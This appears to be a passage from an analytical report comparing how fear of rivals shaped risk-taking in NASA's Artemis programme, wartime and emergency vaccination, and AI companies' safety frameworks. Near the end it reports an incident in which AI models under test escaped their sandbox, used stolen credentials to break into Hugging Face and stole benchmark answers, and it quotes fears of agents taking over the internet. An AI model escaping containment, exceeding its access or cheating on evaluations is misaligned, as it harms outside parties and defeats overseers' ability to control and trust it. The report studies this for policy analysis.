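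Isaacman kept the landing date in 2028. In *Artemis Rewritten*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Chandra (2026) judges that the new plan reduces some risks of the landing but introduces others. Isaacman also wants to launch NASA's big rocket every 10 months instead of every three years, partly because launch teams lose their skills in long gaps. Wayne Hale, a former manager of the shuttle programme, agrees with him about that and about the extra test. But Hale has said it would not bother him if another country landed first, because the goal is a lasting presence on the Moon. So someone can support the plan while caring little about beating China.

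In October the safety panel discussed Artemis IV, which is now to make the landing. Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reports that NASA requires a single uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, but does not require the lander to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit before astronauts depend on it to do so. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said the panel had heard that the lander would need 22 launches' worth of propellant to reach the Moon, while Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, says six to eight. Nobody has yet transferred such propellant between ships in orbit. The panel will recommend that NASA re-examine the mission to reach "a more balanced approach to risk".

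Isaacman spoke at Kennedy Space Center the next day. In his prepared remarks, published in Cowing (2026), *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he described a "new space race" and said that NASA would not delude itself that more time, more money and fewer flights made its work safer. His concern about long gaps between flights is reasonable, but it is not a reason to avoid testing a take-off. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* (2026) reports that he also promised not to compromise safety. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will wait for test results before choosing between the two landers. Two weeks later, in an interview about the race with China, he called the implications "pretty severe" (Gohd (2026), *'I think we will prevail'*).

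China's published plan is more cautious than NASA's on the point that worries the panel. Wang Xiang, a deputy chief designer of China's crewed programme, says an uncrewed lander will first go through as much of the mission as possible, including taking off from the Moon and docking again (David (2026), in *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*). Chinese officials may drop such tests if they fall behind schedule, but for now NASA cannot argue that it has to take this risk because China is taking it.

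### Which date comes first

Isaacman wants to land before China does and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029. He expects China to be able to land within about three years, which means late 2029, so the domestic deadline comes first. If he is right, NASA could spend several months of 2029 testing a take-off and still land before China, missing only the end of the presidential term. China may move faster than he expects, so those extra months are not certain.

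Rivalry in spaceflight seems to work mostly through deadlines. A leader who fears a rival promises a date, and the managers below then have to meet it. Everyone notices a missed launch, whereas managers can misjudge a rival's progress for years without being found out. The deadline also stays in place when the rival has a setback. The Soviet commission, for example, launched Komarov while the Americans were grounded. Voskhod is the main exception, because Korolev was trying to beat a particular American flight.

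NASA did let its landing date slip by four years, though, mainly because the lander wasn't ready, even as officials talked more and more about China. The dangerous period seems to come later, when the machine is nearly ready and managers could meet their date by skipping one more test. Artemis IV should reach that point in 2028. If China announced a long delay before then and NASA still refused to add a take-off test, it would be hard to keep blaming the rival for that decision.

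## Wartime medicine: who accepts the risk, and who bears it?

Medicine offers a way to separate people who accept a risk because they fear an enemy from people who run it because somebody else decided for them. Most civilians can look at the injury figures for a vaccine and refuse it, but soldiers and prisoners often can't. The risk of a widely used vaccine is also easier to measure than that of a new spacecraft, which has to fly many times before anyone can tell how often it fails. Once millions of people have taken a vaccine, doctors can count the injuries and compare them with the harm from the disease.

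### Hepatitis in the yellow fever vaccine

Yellow fever, a virus spread by mosquitoes, killed thousands of workers on the Panama Canal. In January 1941 the US Army ordered vaccination for everyone it had stationed in the tropical parts of the Western Hemisphere. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, the armed forces decided to vaccinate all their troops. By early April 1942 the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity that made the vaccine, had supplied American and British forces with seven million doses.

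The vaccine worked well against yellow fever, but the foundation stabilised it with pooled blood serum from donors in New York, some of whom carried hepatitis B. About 50,000 American soldiers developed jaundice in 1942. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (Seeff and colleagues, 1987) traced 597 veterans and tested their blood for signs of past infection. The usual estimate of 330,000 infections comes from that work. It combines the 50,000 who fell ill with some 280,000 who never knew they had the virus (*Medical Virology of Hepatitis B*). *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* (Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins, 2013), a review of the medical literature, reports 84 deaths.

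Fear of a biological attack had some part in this. According to Hoyt's *Vaccine Innovation* (2006), James Simmons, who ran preventive medicine for the army, recommended the 1941 order because he feared that an enemy might use yellow fever against American troops. One reason to suspect Japan was that a Japanese army doctor had asked the Rockefeller Institute in New York for live yellow fever virus in 1939, which the institute refused to provide. The fear also outlasted the hepatitis epidemic. In August 1943 the general commanding in Hawaii saw no need to vaccinate his troops immediately, but the Office of the Surgeon General's *Yellow fever in the Territory of Hawaii* (1943) urged him to reconsider in case the disease was "used offensively" just before an invasion.

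But most of the reasons that Thomas and colleagues found in the army's records concern natural infection. Planners did not know where they would have to send troops next, and they worried that soldiers arriving from Africa might carry yellow fever to India. In February 1942 a secret committee of scientists told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that biological attack was "distinctly feasible". The committee considered a cattle disease the most urgent danger, though, according to *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, a report by Merck, who directed the American programme. Stimson ordered vaccination for the whole army that month, as Time reported, but the armed forces had been moving towards it since December.

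The Japanese army turned out not to have infectious yellow fever virus, according to Kuno's *The Absence of Yellow Fever in Asia* (2020). The fear was mistaken, but it had some basis, because Japan did have a large germ warfare programme.

The threat helps explain why so many soldiers received the vaccine, but it is a weaker explanation for why the vaccine contained human serum. British doctors had reported in 1938 that 89 of 3,100 people vaccinated against yellow fever developed jaundice two or three months later. By 1940 one of them, George Findlay, had concluded that the pooled serum was the only possible source. Scientists making the same vaccine in Rio de Janeiro reached a similar conclusion that year, removed the serum and solved the problem. Löwy (2021), in *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine*, writes that they could not persuade their American colleagues to do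 the same. She blames arrogance, saying that the Americans trusted their own technique and discounted a warning from a "less developed" country.

Wilbur Sawyer and Johannes Bauer, who made the decision at the Rockefeller Foundation, had a more respectable reason. They knew of the serum-free vaccine, but nobody had fully tested it in the field. They kept a product with a known, occasional side effect rather than switch to a new one that might fail. The war may have left them too little time to test both, but neither man seems to have decided that beating Japan was worth an epidemic of hepatitis.

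The army did not have to choose between yellow fever and hepatitis, because the Brazilian vaccine prevented yellow fever without causing hepatitis. Still, even the contaminated vaccine could have been worth taking. If yellow fever killed a quarter of the soldiers who fell ill, the vaccine would have saved more lives than it took by preventing about 340 cases among the millions who received it. This supports the decision that the physician John Marr and his co-author John Cathey call "prudent" in JPHMP Direct's *Mischaracterization of a Misadventure = Misinformation* (2021). Marr and Cathey also write that only one lot was contaminated, but Thomas and colleagues list nine lots that, on average, gave jaundice to more than one in 20 recipients.

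Once soldiers began to turn yellow, the army acted quickly. On 20 March 1942, the surgeon general sent investigators to California, including Sawyer, who was investigating his own product. At first he hoped the vaccine was not to blame, according to the National Library of Medicine. On 15 April, with the war going badly in the Pacific, the surgeon general stopped all use of the foundation's vaccine, and a serum-free version soon replaced it. The number of cases kept rising until June because the disease took two to five months to appear.

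### Smallpox: an attack that might never come

Sixty years later, fearing an attack, the US government offered civilians a vaccine that it required soldiers to take. This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment on who accepts a risk.

Doctors had eradicated smallpox by 1980, but after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have kept some of the virus. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers proposed vaccinating perhaps 20,000 civilians who would respond to an outbreak. By October, as the United States prepared for war against Iraq, the plan had grown to about half a million health workers. On 13 December President George W. Bush ordered vaccination for a similar number of military personnel and asked the health workers to volunteer, though he said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

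The vaccine contains a live virus related to smallpox, and doctors knew its dangers from the 1960s. Among a million people receiving it for the first time, they expected about 1,000 serious reactions, between 14 and 52 life-threatening ones, and one or two deaths. The government would cause those injuries whether or not anyone attacked. The lives saved depended on an attack, so vaccination was worthwhile only if

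probability of attack ≥ deaths from the vaccine / deaths it would prevent in an attack

The threshold formula applies here too, where the probability of an enemy attack is the unknown. In *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (2003), Bozzette and colleagues calculated that vaccinating health workers across the country would kill 25 people, but would save lives on balance if the chance of an attack on a building was above 22%, or if the chance of a large attack on airports was above 0.2%. Dividing 25 by those probabilities gives the number of lives that vaccination would save in each attack, about 114 in the building and 12,500 at the airports.

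Vaccinating the public as well would raise the number of vaccine deaths to 482. Bozzette and colleagues expected an attack on a building to cause about 300 deaths if doctors isolated the patients and vaccinated their contacts afterwards. Vaccinating everybody beforehand would therefore cause more deaths than it could prevent, even if the attack was certain. The large airport attack would kill about 54,700 people, so public vaccination could prevent as many deaths as it caused only if the probability of that attack was at least 482/54,700, or about 0.9%.

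| Vaccinated in advance | Deaths from the vaccine | Break-even chance: building | Break-even chance: airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 25 | 22% | 0.2% |
| Health workers and public | 482 | None | At least 0.9% |

An individual concerned only with their own safety needs a still higher probability of attack to justify vaccination. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes an attack that infects 1,000 people before anyone notices. Smallpox killed about 30% of its victims, so about 300 of them would die. Spread over 280 million Americans, that is a risk of about 1.1 per million, roughly the same as the risk of dying from the vaccine. A typical American would therefore have needed to be almost certain of an attack for vaccination to make sense. For someone in a city of nine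 million that was sure to be the target, the break-even probability falls to about 3%. These figures omit later infections, but they also omit the option of waiting for an attack, after which the vaccine still works if people receive it within a few days of exposure.

Fewer than 40,000 civilians volunteered, less than a tenth of the number the government wanted. The armed forces vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May 2003. Many hospitals declined to take part, and health workers worried about infecting their patients with the vaccine virus and about who would pay if they fell ill. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until April, three months after the civilian programme began.

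The gap in uptake does not show that soldiers feared Iraq more than nurses did. Troops heading for the Middle East had more reason to expect an attack, and they were younger and healthier on average. They also had no choice. Most military vaccinations are compulsory, according to the Military Vaccine Agency's *Immunization to Protect the U.S. Armed Forces* (2005). The effect of compulsion became clearer in 2005, after a court stopped the military from forcing troops to take a different vaccine, against anthrax. About half of those offered it then refused, although the job and the enemy had not changed.

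Bush had himself vaccinated, saying he could not ask soldiers to run a risk he refused, but he said his family and staff did not need the vaccine. Here the leader shared some of the danger, and his distinction between soldiers and other people matched the one in the models.

The measured risk also left out inflammation of the heart, a complication that American planners had not expected and that doctors found in 37 of the 450,000 military recipients. In March 2003 three recipients, two of them civilian health workers, died of heart attacks. It was never clear that the vaccine had caused those deaths, but civilian vaccination, already slow, almost stopped. The invasion of Iraq began in the same month and turned up no smallpox, so the drop might reflect either the new danger or the fading threat. The threat had faded for the armed forces too, but their members, unlike civilians, could not refuse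 the vaccine, and the military programme had vaccinated more than a million people by 2008.

### Unapproved drugs in the Gulf War

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders had good evidence that Iraq might use chemical weapons, because it had already killed thousands of Iranians and Kurds with them. The Pentagon wanted to give its troops both a vaccine against botulinum toxin and tablets of pyridostigmine bromide, which makes the antidotes to one nerve agent work better if people take it before exposure. Doctors had used pyridostigmine for decades to treat a muscle disease, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved neither product for protecting soldiers. Researchers could not expose volunteers to nerve gas to test the tablets.

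American law normally required informed consent from anyone receiving an experimental drug. On 21 December 1990 the FDA issued a rule letting its commissioner waive consent when obtaining it was "not feasible" in combat. The FDA (1997) later pointed to the lethal weapons the troops might face. The Pentagon also argued that a soldier who refused protection and collapsed would endanger the rest of the unit. That is a stronger argument for compulsion than any that applies to a patient at home. A presidential committee found that the two agencies had deliberated carefully, according to a RAND history on GulfLINK, the Defense Department's website about the Gulf War.

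Roughly a quarter of a million troops took the tablets. About 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine, for which commanders asked for volunteers even though they had permission not to. Iraq never used its chemical or biological weapons in the war, but in 1995 it admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with botulinum toxin.

Many veterans later suffered fatigue, pain and memory problems, and some blamed the tablets. RAND's history, published in the late 1990s, says the data did not support a link, but a federal advisory panel concluded in 2008 that pyridostigmine was one of the likely causes. The military's poor records of who had taken what made the question harder to answer. Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen accused the Pentagon of having "flagrantly violated" its agreements with the FDA (Wolfe, in *Statement on Petition to Repeal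 DOD/FDA Regulation*). A soldier harmed by the tablets had little recourse, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service.

The waiver rule was supposed to be temporary, but it remained in force, available for any later war, until the FDA (1999) revoked it after reviewing what had happened in the Gulf. By then Congress had decided that only the president could waive a soldier's consent. The government took a few months to remove the protection and almost nine years to restore part of it. The FDA also found another way to approve drugs that researchers cannot test on people. In February 2003, weeks before the second war with Iraq, it relied on animal experiments to approve pyridostigmine for use against the nerve agent soman.

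### Prisoners and patients

The yellow fever epidemic created a demand for human subjects, because researchers wanted to know how hepatitis spread and had no animal that could catch it. According to Thomas and colleagues, the army already had commissions of civilian scientists experimenting on prisoners and conscientious objectors in several states. The scientists infected volunteers through injections of blood and well water contaminated with faeces, and showed that hepatitis was at least two different diseases. *The Heat Stability of Hepatitis B Virus* recounts that the first knowledge of how well that virus survives heat also came from such experiments.

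Officials knew that consent mattered. In 1942 A. N. Richards, who chaired the government's Committee on Medical Research, wrote that risky experiments should use only volunteers who had heard the risks explained and had signed a statement. His committee followed that principle in choosing prisoners for a gonorrhoea study. Yet it also paid for wartime research in which doctors tested dysentery vaccines on children in an Ohio orphanage and infected psychiatric patients in Illinois with malaria, according to the historian David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991). Neither group could give meaningful consent. Prisoners could at least refuse, although they might agree in the hope of a shorter sentence.

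In January 1943 the German army began testing yellow fever vaccines on inmates of the Buchenwald concentration camp to see whether its soldiers in Africa would tolerate them. *Before thalidomide*, a study of Nazi typhus research, counts 85 inmates in the first three trials. The doctors did not infect these inmates with yellow fever, but in other experiments they infected inmates with typhus, often killing them. The German army thus shifted the risk of side effects directly from its troops to prisoners, whereas the American army had, in effect, discovered its vaccine's side effects on its own troops.

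The worst medical crimes of the war were deliberate killings, not accidents, so they fall outside this report's question. Johnson (2021), in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731's Human Experimentation*, describes Japanese experiments on captives that were part of a weapons programme, and an American cover-up that delayed their exposure. American officials were willing to use results obtained through other people's suffering, and they protected the experimenters. By then, the enemy they had in mind was the Soviet Union.

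The use of prisoners and patients as research subjects grew in the United States after 1945, which suggests that fear of the enemy had not been the main reason for it. Drug companies tested products in prisons into the 1970s, and from 1956 researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities. Researchers had come out of the war with money, habits and a justification that they could apply to any disease. Their subjects still lacked the power to refuse, which had made them convenient in wartime. People downwind of the nuclear tests had no more say in the risk than these patients did.

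### Swine flu, 1976

In the swine flu programme of 1976, an American government acted out of fear of a virus, with no human enemy involved. In February a young soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of influenza, and tests suggested about 200 others had caught it. The strain resembled the one scientists then thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

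Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers. In August, though nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix, Congress agreed that people injured by the vaccine could claim against the government instead. The pandemic never came, but about 45 million people had volunteered for the injection by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes weakness and sometimes paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and about 30 recipients with the syndrome died.

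In terms of lives alone, the programme was easier to justify than vaccinating the public against smallpox. Thirty deaths among 45 million people is about 0.7 per million. The 1918 pandemic killed some 6,500 Americans per million, so a fully effective vaccine would have been expected to save as many lives as it took even if the chance of a repeat was only about 1 in 10,000. For a pandemic like the milder one of 1968, the chance would have had to be around 1 in 700. But officials had not foreseen Guillain-Barré syndrome, so they can't have made that calculation.

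In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study the government requested, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg argue that officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to people. They could have stored the doses and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. Albert Sabin, who had developed an oral polio vaccine, came to favour that plan, but opponents objected that influenza can cross a country faster than doctors can vaccinate the population.

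Ford's officials feared delay and blame in an election year, much as NASA's managers feared missing a launch. None of this required an enemy. But without an enemy, the officials could not order people to take the vaccine, and about three-quarters of Americans did not take it. The officials also accepted legal responsibility for injuries before the first injection. The government did not do this for soldiers in 1991, and did so only in part for health workers in 2003.

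### The vaccine race of 2020

In 2020 several rival governments wanted a Covid-19 vaccine, and they made different choices about evidence. On 11 August Russia became the first country to register one for general use, after testing it on 76 people and before starting the large trial that would show whether it worked.

Russian officials presented the race as a contest between nations. They named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the satellite, and the head of the state fund that financed it spoke of a "Sputnik moment". As with Voskhod, being first would mainly bring prestige. Russians were also dying of the disease, which was a good reason to hurry but not to register a vaccine before the trial. The factories could produce very few doses that summer, so most of the practical benefit of registering early came from the announcement.

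American officials saw a rival too. In July the United States, Britain and Canada accused hackers linked to Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November. The FDA nevertheless kept its requirement for large trials, and nine vaccine makers promised not to seek approval without results from them. In October the FDA published a further condition, that companies follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the final dose. This made approval before the election practically impossible, and Trump called it a "political hit job". The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, after a trial with about 44,000 participants.

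The American government gained speed differently, by paying companies to manufacture millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It was prepared to throw the doses away, so it risked billions of dollars rather than the safety of the people who would be vaccinated. In most race models a competitor can go faster only by giving up safety, but a rich government can sometimes spend money instead. Russia, which had less money and had started its trials later, was in the position of the laggard in those models.

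American regulators were stricter about vaccines than they had been about the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. In March the FDA allowed hospitals to give the drug to Covid patients on weak evidence, and it withdrew the permission in June when trials found no benefit. That embarrassment may have made the agency more cautious about vaccines. Vaccines also go to healthy people, who have more to lose from a hidden side effect than patients who are already seriously ill, and the FDA worried that the public would refuse a vaccine that looked rushed.

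The Russian gamble succeeded medically. In February 2021 the researchers reported in *The Lancet* that Sputnik V was 91.6% effective in a trial with almost 20,000 participants, although other scientists complained that they could not see the underlying data. But the first people to run the risk had limited freedom to refuse. China had approved a vaccine for its armed forces in June 2020, before large trials, and Russia began a mass vaccination of its own troops that November. Russian civilians were harder to persuade. Three weeks after the *Lancet* report, 62% of respondents to a poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian firm, said they did not want Sputnik V.

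## AI companies: have safety commitments moved with fear of rivals?

The leading AI companies have mostly set their own safety conditions, unlike vaccine makers in 2020, which had to meet a regulator's. They publish these conditions in documents known as safety frameworks. Each framework lists dangerous abilities that the company's models might gain, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will require before going further. Outsiders can see from the dated revisions when a company changed its rules and what reason it gave.

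If companies accept more risk because they fear rivals, we would expect them to loosen their safety rules as competition grows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all loosened theirs in 2025 or early 2026, and each made some rules depend on what other developers do.

| Company and date | Earlier rule | New rule | Rival named | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Put work on hold, or add protective steps, if safeguards are not ready | Following the rules may depend on others adopting similar ones | Other organisations | Looser |
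| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, but may drop if another developer is careless | Other developers | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Following the rules may depend on others | That condition removed | Other organisations | Slightly tighter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Firm promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | Other developers | Looser |
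| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Safeguards begin at "critical" abilities | Some begin at a lower level | None | Tighter |

### Rules that depend on other developers

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first framework in December 2023. It set a "medium" limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced that limit with a judgement about whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two rules may differ less than they seem to, because the new one also concerns the risk that remains after safeguards.

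The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers what happens if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions could achieve. OpenAI might then relax its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more careful than the other developer. OpenAI presented this provision as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision singled out the provision.

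The clause turns into a company rule the threshold formula's argument that one more careless company adds little danger if a careless rival has already exposed the world to it. OpenAI's conditions do prevent the worst kind of spiral, because two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other if each had to stay more careful than the other. But every company with such a clause could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. Each would also judge for itself that its own contribution to the risk was small, and several small contributions can add up to a large one.

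Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up a stronger promise. In 2023 it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic said at the time that it might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

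In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to careless rivals it anticipated.

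The strength of this argument depends on how accidents happen. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 14%, and if one company pauses, it falls to just under 10%, a drop of almost a third. The pause would reduce the risk much less if the other two sped up to take the paused company's customers, or if they had been relying on its safety research. Anthropic's argument holds only if such effects are large, and Anthropic gave no estimate of them.

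The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) firmly promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

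Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. In the race models, a small lead over a determined rival is often the most dangerous position, and it is where Anthropic has kept the most freedom to proceed. It has said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that others pose the same risks anyway, Anthropic's board and a trust set up to protect the company's mission must both approve it. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

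Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, started with a softer promise. It said in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that if a model came close to a dangerous ability before safeguards were ready, it would "put on hold" further work or take extra steps to prevent harm. Early the next year it warned that following its own rules might depend on others adopting similar ones. It removed that warning from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) but still said that some safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant organisations used them.

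Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps two provisions that let rivals affect which risks Google will accept. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. It can also judge its protection against theft adequate if other developers protect similar models equally well. But the framework also adds "tracked" levels, at which Google starts to manage significant risks from less advanced abilities than before. Google did not attribute this tightening to anything its rivals had done.

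Companies have also loosened rules for reasons that have little to do with rivals. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full safety assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval made its staff test often instead of testing well. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements seemed to distort the company's safety work. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. It said the threat did not warrant such protection. Eight days later it released its first model under that standard, so the launch date may also have influenced the change.

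### A company or a state

In explaining why they loosened rules in 2025 or 2026, the three companies referred to competitors, developers and organisations, and none cited a hostile state. A Chinese company could trigger OpenAI's clause, but so could a careless company in California. If fear of an adversary had an effect of its own, one might expect a company to accept more risk when competing with a Chinese developer than with an American one.

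Anthropic's 2023 exception did distinguish enemies from ordinary competitors, since its example of an emergency was a reckless rogue state. A year later, a careless developer anywhere was enough to trigger the exception. Anthropic thus became willing to accept more risk in response to ordinary competitors, which does not suggest that it accepted extra risk only in response to enemies.

Anthropic does fear China. In a 2026 paper about competition with China, it wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". It praised American export controls on advanced chips and warned against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In the Armstrong race model, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions, so citing the threat from China could in principle support caution. The company would have to use the extra lead to take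 those precautions, as it has promised to do when it is far enough ahead of its competitors.

Commercial competition is the simplest explanation for the loosening. One Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. Anthropic (2026) put more weight, in its announcement of the rewrite, on what it had learned over more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described outsiders who thought the company had broken its word and now expected it to take no safety measure that would much interfere with its business plans.

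The fear that Anthropic described in its policy was more about careless rivals than about money. A careless company falls between a commercial competitor and an adversary, because it could endanger everyone without being hostile to anyone. But a company worried only about revenue would also have had good reason to make the same revision. Anthropic's motives should become clearer if it ever has a long lead, because delaying would then cost it money and its argument about careless rivals would no longer apply.

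Investors may also influence safety commitments, though safety frameworks show little evidence of it. AI companies need enormous sums for computing, and a promise to stop work without warning could frighten investors. Managers would then have a reason to drop the promise even if they were not worried about any particular rival. No company has given this reason, and few would be likely to.

### The Hugging Face break-in

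In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed an accident that occurred while it was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, on a benchmark of hacking skills. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models broke out of their closed test environment and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Using stolen credentials, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own tests had caused it.

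On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan reports that they held back because they feared that a company that slowed alone could lose ground to less careful rivals, and that a general pause could give China an advantage. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

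OpenAI nevertheless slowed some of its work. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

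OpenAI said the break-in and the test results for Astra had made this work more urgent. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", so he was still thinking about rivals. However, OpenAI did not use its clause about careless developers, and the changes it announced made its rules stricter.

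In September Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown a group of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The break-in did little harm, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. Anthropic had found less severe incidents involving its own models.

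In February Anthropic cited its competitors when it gave up the promise to pause, and seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow down. Nothing suggests that competition had eased in between, so new evidence about the danger is a better explanation for the change. Some of that evidence came before the break-in. In a June essay Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, proved that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Strategic Air Command and NASA likewise became more careful after accidents while the Soviet Union was still a rival.

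Amodei had also changed his mind about what a slowdown could achieve. He thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He wrote that researchers could learn this from the new models, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. In the threshold formula, Δp, the accident risk that haste adds, had grown because waiting could now reduce the risk by more.

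### Slowing down without losing to China

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, to check whether each company kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law hindered them. Separately, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

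Anthropic took only the first step, admitting evaluators, by itself. That meant spending some money and giving up some secrecy, but it need not slow the company much. The larger sacrifice, slower progress, depended on other companies joining in. American nuclear officials likewise found it easier to make warheads safe in a fire than to fit locks that might delay their use. Amodei was open about wanting to protect his company's position, and wrote that a coordinated plan could gain time without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

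That condition limits how long a delay the plan allows. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of China's and agree to delay a dangerous new generation of models by a year. China would reach that generation first unless it also slowed down or ran short of chips. To get the year or two Amodei wants, the United States would therefore need a longer lead or an agreement with China. He wants to pursue both, by keeping the export controls and holding talks with China. But China may see less reason to slow down while the United States is trying to hold it back.

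In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) put China first among his reasons for rejecting a complete stop: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thought that AI's benefits were too great to give up and that it could be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, he added, "we would stop". Taken at face value, this means that fear of China justifies some risk but not every risk. Arthur Compton expressed a similar view about fear of the Nazis and the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Amodei did not give a probability at which he would stop.

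The same essay outlines a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI could take over its own development, and pace progress at the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and Amodei described its other voluntary actions as first steps towards following the framework, which he hoped to formalize over time. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so it would remove the company's stated reason for abandoning its old promise, at least for American rivals.

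### What the companies did

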